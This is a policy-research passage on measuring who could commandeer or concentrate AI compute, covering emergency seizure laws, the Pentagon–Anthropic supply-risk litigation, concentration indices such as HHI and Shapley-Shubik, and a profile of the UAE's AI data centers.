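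The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions that involve foreign interests, after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The president could use it to stop an American developer from serving foreign customers, but it is poorly suited to commandeering a domestic company. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but may need two thirds of both houses to override a veto. Courts can also be slow. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the Act does not authorize tariffs, a year after President Trump began using it to impose them.

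The main limit on a US president's power to seize a company comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The government held the mills for 55 days before the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three, holding that a president's power to do this must come from "an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself".

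A president who wanted to seize a data center would first look for a statute. Congress let the requisition powers in the Defense Production Act lapse in 1953, but the Military Selective Service Act still lets the president "take immediate possession of any plant, mine, or other facility" whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military "articles or materials". The government must pay fair compensation. It is unclear whether answers from an AI model count as articles or materials, so the coder should mark this power as "uncertain".

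### China, the United Kingdom and France

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to "support, assist and cooperate with" intelligence work. Article 17 lets intelligence officers requisition or take priority use of communications equipment, premises and buildings. This could arguably cover the temporary use of a data center, though the article does not mention computing.

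The National Defense Mobilization Law goes further, but only after the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress orders mobilization. Governments from the county level up can then requisition "civilian resources", which include facilities, equipment and premises. The law also obliges men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform defense service, so it could cover a data center's engineers as well as its chips.

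In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations that allow the "requisition or confiscation of property (with or without compensation)". Even without an emergency, the National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets a minister block or undo a business deal if that is "necessary and proportionate" to address a risk to national security. In 2022 the government used it to make Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, sell 86% of a factory in Newport, Wales. The government can use the Act to force an owner to sell, but the Act does not transfer the company to the state.

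France is a useful fourth case because Mistral runs its models for the French armed forces on the state's infrastructure. Since a 2023 reform, the cabinet can respond to a serious threat by requisitioning "any natural or legal person" and the goods and services the government needs. The power covers employees directly because "natural person" means a human being.

| Law | Who can use it | Emergency needed | First outside check | Duration | Compensation | Past use |
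|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Defense Production Act (priority orders) | President and agencies | None | Courts, no deadline | Until the order is filled | Contract price | Routine |
| US emergency economic powers | President | Declared, over a foreign threat | Courts, no deadline | One year, renewable | None required | Frequent, mostly sanctions |
| China's intelligence law | Intelligence agencies | None | None that is independent | Until the task ends | Costs and losses | Mostly secret |
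| China's mobilization law | Standing Committee, then local governments | Threat to sovereignty, unity or security | None that is independent | While needed | Direct losses | No known national mobilization |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | King in Council, or a senior minister if urgent | Threat of serious damage | Parliament, seven days after receiving the regulations | 30 days, renewable | Optional | None, even during Covid-19 |
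| UK National Security and Investment Act | A minister | None | Courts | Until lifted | None required | Newport, 2022 |
| France's Defense Code | Cabinet | Present or foreseeable threat | Courts, 48 hours in urgent rights cases | While needed | Losses | None known against an AI company |

The British emergency power lets ministers confiscate property without compensation, which makes it look the most alarming, but it lapses within days unless both houses of Parliament approve it. China's intelligence law allows less but has no comparable check. Combining the fields into a single score would hide this difference, so the coder should publish them separately.

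### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute over Anthropic's use restrictions is a good test of the scheme because court papers record both the threats and the actions. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the undisputed facts. On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's executives to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude by 5 p.m. on February 27. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and stop other agencies from working with it, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since the designation implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security, while using the Act implies that it is essential to national security.

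Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and about an hour later Hegseth barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. Some agencies cut off Claude that day, four days before the Pentagon's formal determination. The day after the determination, an under secretary emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

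| Measure | What officials did | What judges held | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Threatened to use it | No ruling | Not used |
| Order to all agencies | Announced it February 27 | Unlawful retaliation, without due process | Struck down |
| Ban on contractors' business with Anthropic | Announced it February 27 | No legal authority for it | Struck down |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Signed it March 3 | Unlawful | Struck down |
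| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Signed it March 3 | Lawful, by two votes to one | In force, rehearing requested |

The courts reached different results on the two designations partly because the statutes differ. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "subvert" a system, while Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the D.C. Circuit as having "no quarrel" with the California judge's reading of Section 3252, the narrower law. But the courts disagreed about motive, with the California judge finding that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism and the D.C. Circuit holding that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term.

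*Youngstown* did not help Anthropic. The company argued that the president had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products, but the California judge rejected that claim because Anthropic had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. She instead relied on free-speech and due-process grounds to block the agencies from carrying out the order. *Youngstown* therefore seems to protect a company better against seizure than against the loss of government business.

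The dispute also shows that the time courts take to block a government's measures can vary widely. The California court blocked the measures before it on March 26, 27 days after the first of them, according to the appeal brief from Anthropic (2026). On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, partly because the country was in "an active military conflict". That designation has now lasted nine months. Judges may therefore be slowest to intervene during a war, when a government is most likely to claim emergency powers. Someone who needed control of an AI system for only two weeks could have achieved their aim before either court ruled.

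Morse thinks the full appeals court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic's request was still pending in November.

None of the six powers quite describes what the Pentagon did when it labeled Anthropic a supply risk. Anthropic's lawyer told the judges in May that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without the label, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The label also stopped contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. A dataset should include this kind of exclusion as a seventh power, because a company that fears it may change its product without being ordered to.

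### One provision, two coders

Section 4713 lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Careful coders can disagree about whether "manipulate" includes a company openly building restrictions into its own model.

The majority read the word to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, with no bad motive required. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the words around it limited it to subversive acts that involve deception. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) sets out both readings. CCIA, a trade association, supported Anthropic in court, but its account of the disagreement agrees with other reports. In the table, one coder follows the majority and the other follows the dissent:

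| Field | Coder A (majority) | Coder B (dissent) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can invoke it | Agency head | Agency head |
| Emergency needed | None | None |
| First outside check | D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days | D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |
| Duration | No fixed end | No fixed end |
| Compensation | None | None |
| Bad intent needed | No | Yes |
| Covers open limits on use | Yes | No |

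The coders agree on five of seven entries, or 71%, but not on whether an agency can punish a developer for its terms of use. The overall agreement rate can therefore be high even when coders have a serious dispute. Urgency would not change the entry in the emergency field, because under section 4713 it only lets the agency delay notifying the supplier.

Coder A's entries describe the law as it has stood since September 25, so they belong in the main dataset. Coder B's should be kept beside them as an alternative, with a note that the full court may rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The correct code could therefore change twice within a year, even though the statute's wording has been the same since Congress passed it in 2018.

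If Coder A is right, any company that replaces Anthropic could face the same penalty for keeping restrictions the Pentagon dislikes. That would weaken one of the safeguards described earlier, a developer's ability to make its model refuse requests.

### Bills before Congress

Congress may add to the government's power to block a release. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

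None of these proposals is law, so they belong in a separate list. If one passes, the coder should check whether it lets government agencies use a model that the regulator has blocked for everyone else, because such an exemption could give officials exclusive access to a dangerous model that the law was meant to keep off the market.

### What existing datasets offer

Political scientists and economists have already coded emergency powers in most of the world's constitutions. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) describes an index that covers, among other things, who can declare an emergency, who has to approve it and what extra powers the government then gets. The Comparative Constitutions Project, a collection of coded constitutions going back to 1789, records similar details. Both can save researchers a lot of work in coding who can invoke a power and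 which emergency it requires, especially for countries whose constitutions have long chapters on emergencies.

These datasets cover constitutions but not ordinary statutes, so they leave out most of the laws discussed in this section. The US Constitution has very little on emergencies, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, has counted more than 120 emergency powers in American statutes. Britain has no single written constitution to code. An index of constitutional powers could therefore make both governments look much weaker than they are.

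The datasets also omit powers that don't require an emergency. Hegseth excluded Anthropic without having to declare one, and a British minister can block the sale of a data center without one. A general code for taking property also doesn't show whether a government could make a company retrain a model. The best approach is to take the constitutional fields from these datasets and add the statutes by hand, starting with countries that have frontier developers or large numbers of chips.

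### Law and practice

Governments can get more from a company than the law allows them to demand. In August 2025 President Trump called for the chief executive of Intel, the American chipmaker, to resign. About two weeks later, Intel agreed to sell the government a stake of roughly 10%, although no law required it to. The government paid largely with grants it had already awarded to Intel. Beijing's advice not to buy H200 chips had a similar effect on Chinese companies.

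Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic had no legal basis, but it could still have done great damage. The Northern District of California cited unrebutted evidence from Anthropic that its revenue from military contractors and similar customers would fall by 50% to 100% if the measures took effect again. A coder who looked only at valid laws would score this kind of pressure as zero. The dataset needs a separate record of incidents that lists what the officials wanted, which law they cited (if any), whether the company gave in, and how long a court took to respond.

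Other powers are weaker in practice than the law suggests. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order under a 1952 law on the supply of goods, giving itself a veto over decisions at Nexperia, the company from the Newport case. The order gave the government power over the head office but not over the factory in Dongguan, China, which packages most of Nexperia's chips. China then blocked exports from the factory, and Nexperia's Chinese unit told its staff they could disregard instructions from the Dutch headquarters. Carmakers began to run short of parts, and the Dutch minister suspended the order in November.

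An AI developer could be even harder to take over because its staff can leave. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The Defense Production Act excludes "contracts of employment", so an American president could not use it to make engineers stay. French and Chinese requisition laws can cover people, but officials cannot easily make a requisitioned researcher come up with good ideas or point out mistakes.

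How much protection the public gets from staff refusing to cooperate depends on what the government wants to do. A government that seized a data center to run an existing model for a month might need only a few administrators, electricity and the model's weights, but one that wanted to build the next frontier model would need most of the researchers for a year or more. For each power to take over a company, the coder should therefore estimate how long the company's AI would remain useful if the staff refused to cooperate.

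## Calculating how concentrated control is inside a country

The earlier steps list who owns, runs, uses and can lawfully commandeer a country's compute. The next step is to calculate from that list how few people could use AI against everyone else. Economists and political scientists have several formulas for concentration. These can give opposite answers about the same country, so it helps to try them first on a small invented country.

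### Five holders and one task

Suppose five organizations, A to E, hold all of a country's AI compute, with 40%, 25%, 15%, 10% and 10% of it. The simplest measure is the share of the largest holders. A has 40%, the top two have 65% and the top three have 80%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes account of every holder by squaring the percentages and adding them up:

40² + 25² + 15² + 10² + 10² = 2,650

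One holder with everything would have an HHI of 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized holders that would produce the same score, here about 3.8. US agencies that review mergers call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, according to Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The agencies chose that threshold to protect competition, and there is no reason to expect the danger of a coup to begin at the same number.

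The HHI also doesn't measure what anyone could do with the compute. Suppose a task needs 60% of the country's capacity. No holder can do it alone, but A and B can do it together, so the smallest sufficient coalition has two members. A could also do it with two of the other three holders instead of B, but doing it without A would take all four of the others.

The Shapley-Shubik index measures how often each holder is decisive. The calculation covers every order in which the holders could join a coalition one at a time. In each order, the decisive holder is the one whose share brings the total to at least 60%. Five holders can join in 120 orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). A is decisive in 54 of them: all 24 where it joins third, all 24 where it joins fourth, and the six where it joins second, right after B. It is never decisive when it joins first, because 40% is too little, or last, because the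 others already have 60%.

| Holder | Share of compute | Orders in which it is decisive | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 54 | 0.45 |
| B | 25% | 24 | 0.20 |
| C | 15% | 14 | 0.117 |
| D | 10% | 14 | 0.117 |
| E | 10% | 14 | 0.117 |

C has 50% more compute than D but no more power, because any coalition that has enough compute with C would still have enough with D in C's place. *Market Definition* (2024), which applies the index to merger screening, gives a similar example in which two firms have equal power although one has twice the other's market share.

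A small change in the task's compute requirement can change these results substantially. If the task needs 61% instead of 60%, the other four can no longer do it without A, so A gains a veto. A's index rises to 0.62, and D's and E's fall to 0.03. Estimates of how much compute a task needs can be off by a factor of ten, so an analyst should calculate the index for a range of requirements and report where the answer changes.

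If one person controls both A and B, the HHI rises by twice the product of the two shares (2 × 40 × 25 = 2,000) to 4,650, equivalent to about 2.2 equal-sized holders. But this person has 65% of the compute and needs nobody else, so the index is 1 for them and 0 for everyone else.

Finally, if A and B are separate again and the task needs only 10%, every holder can act alone. Whoever joins first is decisive, so each holder has an index of 0.20.

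### Sufficiency and exclusivity

Five organizations would each score 0.20 if any one of them could do the task alone. They would also each score 0.20 if the task needed all the compute and all five had to agree. Equal scores therefore don't show whether one organization could act without the others. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) proposes a single measure of how concentrated voting power is, and requires it to give the same score to a rule that lets anyone approve a proposal as to a rule that requires everyone's approval. That requirement makes sense for measuring how evenly a voting rule spreads power, but someone worried about a coup would consider the two rules opposites.

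The analyst has to ask whether an actor can do a given task (sufficiency) and whether others are unable to match or stop that actor (exclusivity).

| Case | HHI | Shapley-Shubik index | Smallest sufficient coalition | Can the rest match it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task needs 60% | 2,650 | 0.45, 0.20 and three of 0.117 | A and B | No |
| Task needs 60%, one person controls A and B | 4,650 | 1 for that person | One person | No |
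| Task needs 10% | 2,650 | 0.20 each | Any one holder | Yes |
| Task needs 100% | 2,650 | 0.20 each | All five | Nobody is left |

If a task needs more than half of a country's compute, at most one group can have enough to do it at any given time. If it needs less, rivals may have enough too. Most of the tasks in the earlier calculations need far less than half of a large country's compute. Many actors in such a country will therefore have enough chips, and exclusivity will depend more on who has an unreleased model or the necessary data.

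An organization may also have as many chips as another and still be unable to stop it. If an army reads everyone's messages, a university with as many chips can't make those messages private again. The university's chips help more against cyberattacks, because it can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. To stop the army, someone has to cut the power, close an account, withdraw the model or refuse an order. The dataset should list the people who can do these things separately from rival chip holders.

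### The same chips by owner, operator and user

Suppose A to E are owners, and C, D and E hire the same contractor to run their data centers. The shares by operator are then 40%, 25% and 35%, and the HHI rises from 2,650 to 3,450. Any two of the three operators can reach 60% together, so each has an index of one third. The largest holder's index was 0.45 before, so it has become less powerful even though the HHI has risen.

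A company that supplies management software to all five sites might be able to shut them all down but not run anything on them. The analyst should record such a supplier as having a veto but no share of the compute. A shared chief executive is more dangerous, because one person can give orders at several companies. Elon Musk runs both SpaceX and Tesla, for example, so their compute should count as one holding when calculating who could act alone.

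A count of compute by owner does not show changes in who uses it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes an agreement in which Anthropic rents all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 accounts for more than half of the 550,000 H100e that SpaceX's two sites had at the end of 2025.

Measured concentration could be highest when sites are grouped by who could legally take command of them. If one official could lawfully take over every site, the HHI would be 10,000 no matter who owned the chips. A more realistic version would attribute to the official only the sites they could take over and keep running before a court intervened.

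Tracing ownership to the top of a chain can lower measured concentration as well as raise it. In *Who Owns the Online Media?*, Matter and Widmer (2026) traced the owners of thousands of news websites in ten countries and measured each market's HHI by readership. Poland's HHI was 2,600 when they treated each site as separate, but 1,600 when they assigned readers to the ultimate owners. Many of the ownership chains ended in a large number of small shareholders.

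Matter and Widmer also found decent evidence that owners influence what their companies do. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of the events two news sites covered averaged 0.42 if they had the same immediate owner and 0.04 otherwise. The same pair of sites also covered more similar events when they shared an owner than when they did not. Owners may have less influence over how data centers are used, because reusing an article costs a publisher almost nothing, while secretly redirecting a data center would require the help of its staff.

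### Votes and people inside a company

Treating a company as a single holder leaves out who makes its decisions. Some technology companies have a class of shares with ten votes each, which founders usually hold. If a founder owns 10% of the shares, all in this class, and every other share has one vote, the founder has 53% of the votes. The analyst should therefore record voting rights separately from rights to profits.

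Some shares in Meta and in Alphabet, Google's parent, carry ten votes each. According to company filings from 2025, Mark Zuckerberg held about 61% of Meta's votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together held just over half of Alphabet's. Larry Ellison had about 40% of Oracle. Matter and Widmer count 20% of votes as control, and no shareholder in Microsoft or Amazon has that much. They cite earlier research in which slightly more than half of the listed companies studied worldwide had no such shareholder.

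Here the Shapley-Shubik index describes real votes. Suppose one shareholder has 40% and thousands of tiny shareholders have the other 60%. If they line up in random order, the large shareholder is decisive when the small ones ahead of it hold between 10% and 50%. That range covers 40 of their 60 percentage points, so the large shareholder's index is two thirds. In practice, some of the other shareholders are investment funds with larger blocks, which changes the result somewhat.

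*Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026), a review of such measures, cites a finding that less than 2% of the world's shareholders are enough to control more than 80% of listed capital. But shareholders elect directors, who appoint managers, who direct the engineers, so a controlling shareholder who wanted to misuse a data center at short notice would still depend on the people who run it.

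The analyst should also count how many people must agree to run a job and how many refusals would block it. Suppose a job at one company needs any five of its 50 administrators. Plotters would need to persuade only five, and the job would be blocked only if 46 refused. At another company, the job needs five particular people who each hold a different key, so one refusal would block it. Both companies would report that a job needs five people, so the dataset should record the number of refusals as well.

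### The United States

The five largest US cloud and internet companies increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for those five companies and three smaller owners. The last column compares each holding with the 116,000 H100s needed to run 500,000 agents, based on the earlier calculation.

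| Owner | H100e | Share of the world's 20 million | Multiple of the agents' requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% | 43 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 million | 18% | 30 |
| Amazon | 2.5 million | 13% | 22 |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 12% | 20 |
| Oracle | 1 million | 5% | 9 |
| CoreWeave | 852,000 | 4% | 7 |
| SpaceX | 550,000 | 3% | 5 |
| Tesla | 120,000 | 0.6% | 1 |

The HHI of world compute by owner is therefore about 1,270, equivalent to about eight equal-sized holders. Google's lead depends on its own TPU chips, which provide almost 4 million of its 5 million H100e, and Epoch AI warns that conversions to H100e are approximate. If TPUs did a quarter less useful work than rated, Google's share would fall to 21% and the HHI to about 1,160.

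These are shares of the world's compute, and some of the chips are outside the United States. The delivery figures from Epoch AI, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, leave 18% for all other countries. If the five companies own nothing in China, they can have at most that 18% abroad. At least 53 of their 71 percentage points must then be in the United States:

(71 − 18) ÷ 72 = 74%

The five companies' maximum share of compute in the United States depends on how much of it belongs to others. CoreWeave, SpaceX and Tesla own about 7.6% of the world total. If nearly all of that is in the United States, the five companies can own at most about 90% of the compute there ((72 − 7.6) ÷ 72 = 89%, plus a little because some of CoreWeave's sites are abroad).

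| Change to the inputs | The five companies' share of compute in the US |
|---|---|
| None | 74% to 90% |
| 75% of compute in the US and 15% in China, as in the list of known clusters | 81% to 90% |
| 67% in the US, the earlier estimate for deliveries before 2026 | 72% to 89% |
| The five own two thirds of the world total instead of 71% | 68% to 90% |

The second row uses the figures from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The last row uses a lower total that Epoch AI gave in its newsletter. The minimum changes more than the maximum, but in every case the five companies own at least two thirds of the compute in the country.

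If each company keeps the same fraction of its chips abroad, the HHI inside the United States is between about 1,400 and 2,000. The merger agencies call a market "highly concentrated" above 1,800, so we cannot tell from the data whether American compute meets that standard. Two or three companies together hold a majority of American compute.

A count of compute on American soil should exclude the five companies' overseas chips, but a count of compute Americans could use may need to include them, because an engineer in Seattle can run a model on chips in Ireland. With those chips included, the five companies have between 79% and 90% of all compute that is either in the United States or belongs to them.

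The last column of the ownership table is more informative about a seizure of power than any of these percentages. All eight companies own enough chips to run the 500,000 agents, though Tesla only barely. If SpaceX and Tesla count as one, at least seven separate managements could run the agents without another company's chips. If the requirement were ten times as large, only Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would own enough. In both cases, a company would have to take chips away from paying customers or its own products, and people would notice.

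El Capitan, the federal government's largest running machine in the earlier count, has 44,000 H100e, too few to run the 500,000 agents. The companies can therefore match one another, but few organizations outside the industry have enough compute to match any of them. An official who could command several of the companies at once would face much less competition than the HHI suggests.

Concentration can also be calculated by user. The five frontier developers that Epoch AI tracks used 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by then were operating, so these developers used between 38% and 51% of the operating total. Their squared shares of that total add up to between 330 and 580. If shares are instead calculated from the five developers' combined compute, the HHI is about 2,200. The world total is the better denominator for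 tasks that an open-weight model can do, and the developers' combined total is better for tasks that need the strongest models.

### Missing holders

About 16% of the world's compute belongs to owners that appear neither in the table nor in Epoch AI's Chinese category. Akimitsu keeps such a remainder in the total but doesn't square it, which makes the result a lower bound. For an upper bound, if no missing owner has more than a given share, the missing owners can add at most that share times the remainder. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave, with about 4%, is probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia compute. If no missing owner is larger than CoreWeave, they add at most about 70 points. Treating the Chinese companies' 5% the same way adds about 20 more, for a maximum of about 1,360.

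Unknown small owners therefore barely affect the HHI, but one hidden cluster can change who is able to carry out the task. In the invented country, let each 1% of known compute be one unit, and suppose the analyst has missed a cluster of 25 units. The task still needs 60 units, because its size does not depend on how many chips the country has.

| Owner of the hidden cluster | HHI | What changes |
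|---|---|---|
| Nobody on the list | 2,096 | C, D, E and the new holder have 60 units and can match A and B |
| A | 3,376 | A has 65 units and needs nobody |

In the first case, the country is safer than it looked before the cluster was discovered, while in the second, A could already have acted alone. A hidden cluster is most worrying when its holder already has almost enough capacity to act alone. Analysts with limited time should therefore search for hidden capacity at the largest holders and the security services before listing every small cloud company.

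### Published measures of AI concentration

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract deals, investments, partnerships and other ties in the AI industry from more than 13,000 public documents, and identified about 9,700 organizations. They calculated an HHI of 0.054 for compute and hardware, or 540 on the 10,000-point scale, which is equivalent to about 18 equal-sized actors.

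That is less than half of the 1,270 calculated from Epoch AI's ownership estimates because Cen and colleagues count relationships rather than chips, so a contract for ten servers has the same weight as one for a large data center. They acknowledge that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration. They also conclude that concentration is rising, but their evidence is mixed. The top 10% of actors hold a larger share of relationships than before, but the number of equal-sized actors implied by the HHI has also risen, which means the HHI has fallen. Both can happen when many tiny companies enter an industry. The dataset is better for finding shared suppliers and investors than for measuring who holds compute.

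Akimitsu calculates an HHI for each stage of the AI supply chain. Cloud services score 1,410 and frontier model use scores about 1,150, while advanced chip packaging scores 8,100 and the most advanced lithography machines score 10,000. The cloud figure measures revenue, not chips, but is close to the 1,270 for compute. The figure for model use is less reliable because it comes from one platform, OpenRouter, where Chinese models accounted for about 66% of activity.

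The same paper's HHI depends heavily on the unit, staying near 500 for organizations that release frontier models but exceeding 5,000 for their home countries. Akimitsu concludes that the most serious concentration is among the suppliers of chips and minerals. That conclusion is convincing for the risk of shortages but less relevant to the risk of a seizure of power, because a monopoly on lithography machines does not let anyone run or switch off chips already installed.

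*The AI Power Disparity Index*, by Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, proposes a broader measure. The index would combine an actor's resources, the means it can use, the range of matters it can influence and the degree of that influence. Experts would help choose the indicators, and there are no scores yet. Kim and colleagues list reducing power to resources or to a single number among the common mistakes in measuring it. The index is meant to avoid the first mistake, but the second will be harder to avoid because a high value on one dimension could hide a low value on another in any composite score. For example, a ministry with modest resources might get an average score even though nobody can refuse its orders.

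*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* focuses on actors who combine AI with other advantages, such as a government that already has a security apparatus. That combination is closer to exclusivity than anything a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures. By Epoch AI's figures, however, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about 55% of the world's AI compute, not over two thirds as the paper states. The total reaches two thirds only when Meta is included.

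### Are compute shares like votes?

A serious objection to using the Shapley-Shubik index for compute is that it models voting, whereas chip holders do not vote with their chips and nothing happens automatically when a coalition reaches 60%. The index also treats every order in which holders could join a coalition as equally likely, although two ministries under one president are much more likely to cooperate than two rival companies.

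Compute rarely has a sharp threshold either. A coalition with half the chips it wants can often do the same job in twice the time, so a training run that takes 145 days would take 290. A threshold appears mainly when the coalition has a deadline, such as finishing before a court can rule. Adding up shares also assumes that the chips can work together, which is often false for training. A coalition short of compute may also be able to rent more without persuading another holder to join.

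Power indices give different results even for bodies that hold real votes. A permanent member of the UN Security Council has about 100 times the power of a non-permanent one by the Shapley-Shubik index, 10 times by the Banzhaf index and 2.5 times by the Deegan-Packel index, according to Abe. The Deegan-Packel index counts only coalitions with no unnecessary members and treats them as equally likely. For the invented country's 60% task, it gives B, which has 25% of the compute, a score of 0.15 and D, which has 10%, a score of 0.18. An analyst could make B look stronger or weaker than D by choosing the index.

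Because of this objection, a power index is mostly unsuitable as a score for compute. It remains useful for shareholder meetings and boards, where people vote, and for finding the requirements at which a holder gains or loses a veto. The objection applies less to the smallest sufficient coalition, because calculating it only requires knowing how much compute each group could bring together by a deadline. An analyst should calculate it for several task sizes, name the people in each coalition, and list who could stop them. The country's HHI matters very little if one of those lists consists of a minister and four administrators.

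## Applying the measures to the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven monarchies, and its president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, also rules the richest of them, Abu Dhabi. American cloud companies run data centers in the UAE, and G42, a local company controlled by one of the president's brothers, leads the construction of one of the largest AI campuses outside the United States. The profile below describes the country as of December 5, 2026.

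### Capacity that is running

The figure most often quoted for the UAE is 5 gigawatts, the planned size of the Abu Dhabi campus that the UAE and US presidents unveiled in May 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The campus's first gigawatt is a cluster called Stargate UAE, whose first phase is 200 megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed 0 megawatts in operation on November 23, 2026.

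The opening of Stargate UAE's first phase has slipped. Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, promised it for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). By June the date was "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*. Epoch AI expects it in December, but its newest satellite image is from November 2025, so the forecast relies on the pace of construction up to then. A similar data center in the emirate of Ajman is more than a year late and also due in December.

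Epoch AI estimates the first phase at 253,000 H100e, or about 101,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at 2.5 H100e each. It projects 2.02 million H100e for the full gigawatt in January 2028, which is eight times the compute from five times the power, because it assumes that later buildings will hold more efficient chips. With the same chips throughout, the total would be about 1.27 million H100e. The date may also be optimistic, since G42 said in October 2025 that the full gigawatt would take three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), which would mean late 2028.

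The other 4 gigawatts should count as zero for now. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and officials now expect to spread the rest of the project over several sites, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) notes that the full campus could also use a quarter as much power as the whole country does now.

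Microsoft's chips are easier to count because the company published a number. In November 2025 it had the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country, or about 6,900 H100e. It also had licenses for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, or 19,000 H100e, which had not yet shipped, according to The Standard's *Microsoft to invest over US$15bln in UAE*. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed reviews Microsoft's plans* combines the two as "over 80,000 A100-class chips", almost four times the capacity installed at that time. The second batch was due within months, so it has probably arrived by now.

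Microsoft also planned $5.5 billion of capital spending in the UAE from 2026 to 2029. At Stargate's estimated cost of about $30,000 per H100e, that would buy at most 183,000 H100e. The plan may have grown since, because *Microsoft adds $2B to its Gulf spending through 2030* (Constantin, 2026) reports about $2 billion of new spending for four Gulf states.

### Sites

| Site | Chip owner | Operator | Intended users | Chip supplier |
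|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | Probably G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI, and its customers in the UAE | Nvidia |
| Rest of the campus | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Ajman | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Microsoft's data centers | Microsoft | Microsoft | Cloud customers, public and private | Nvidia |
| Amazon's data centers | Amazon | Amazon | Cloud customers | Unknown |

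Stargate UAE is located in the UAE and probably owned there, but its operators, main user and supplier are American. Khazna, a G42 company, is developing the site, and OpenAI and Oracle are to run the cluster, according to Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE*. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said that the cluster, at its full capacity of one gigawatt, could connect every government agency in the country to the most advanced models. The Abu Dhabi government signed agreements with OpenAI in the autumn (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). It is unknown how much of the cluster the government may use.

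In October 2025, G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD and others about the rest of the campus, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). A table of owners should not include these companies on the basis of talks alone.

### Who controls G42

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42, so the same man oversees the security services and the main AI company. Microsoft calls G42 the UAE's "sovereign AI company", but that label doesn't show who owns the shares, and this profile has no figure for Tahnoon's stake. Whether the family or the state owns G42 could matter in a power struggle, because Tahnoon might keep the company even if the president dismissed him as security adviser.

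| Body | Role in AI | Person in charge |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | Leads the campus, probably owns Stargate's chips | Sheikh Tahnoon |
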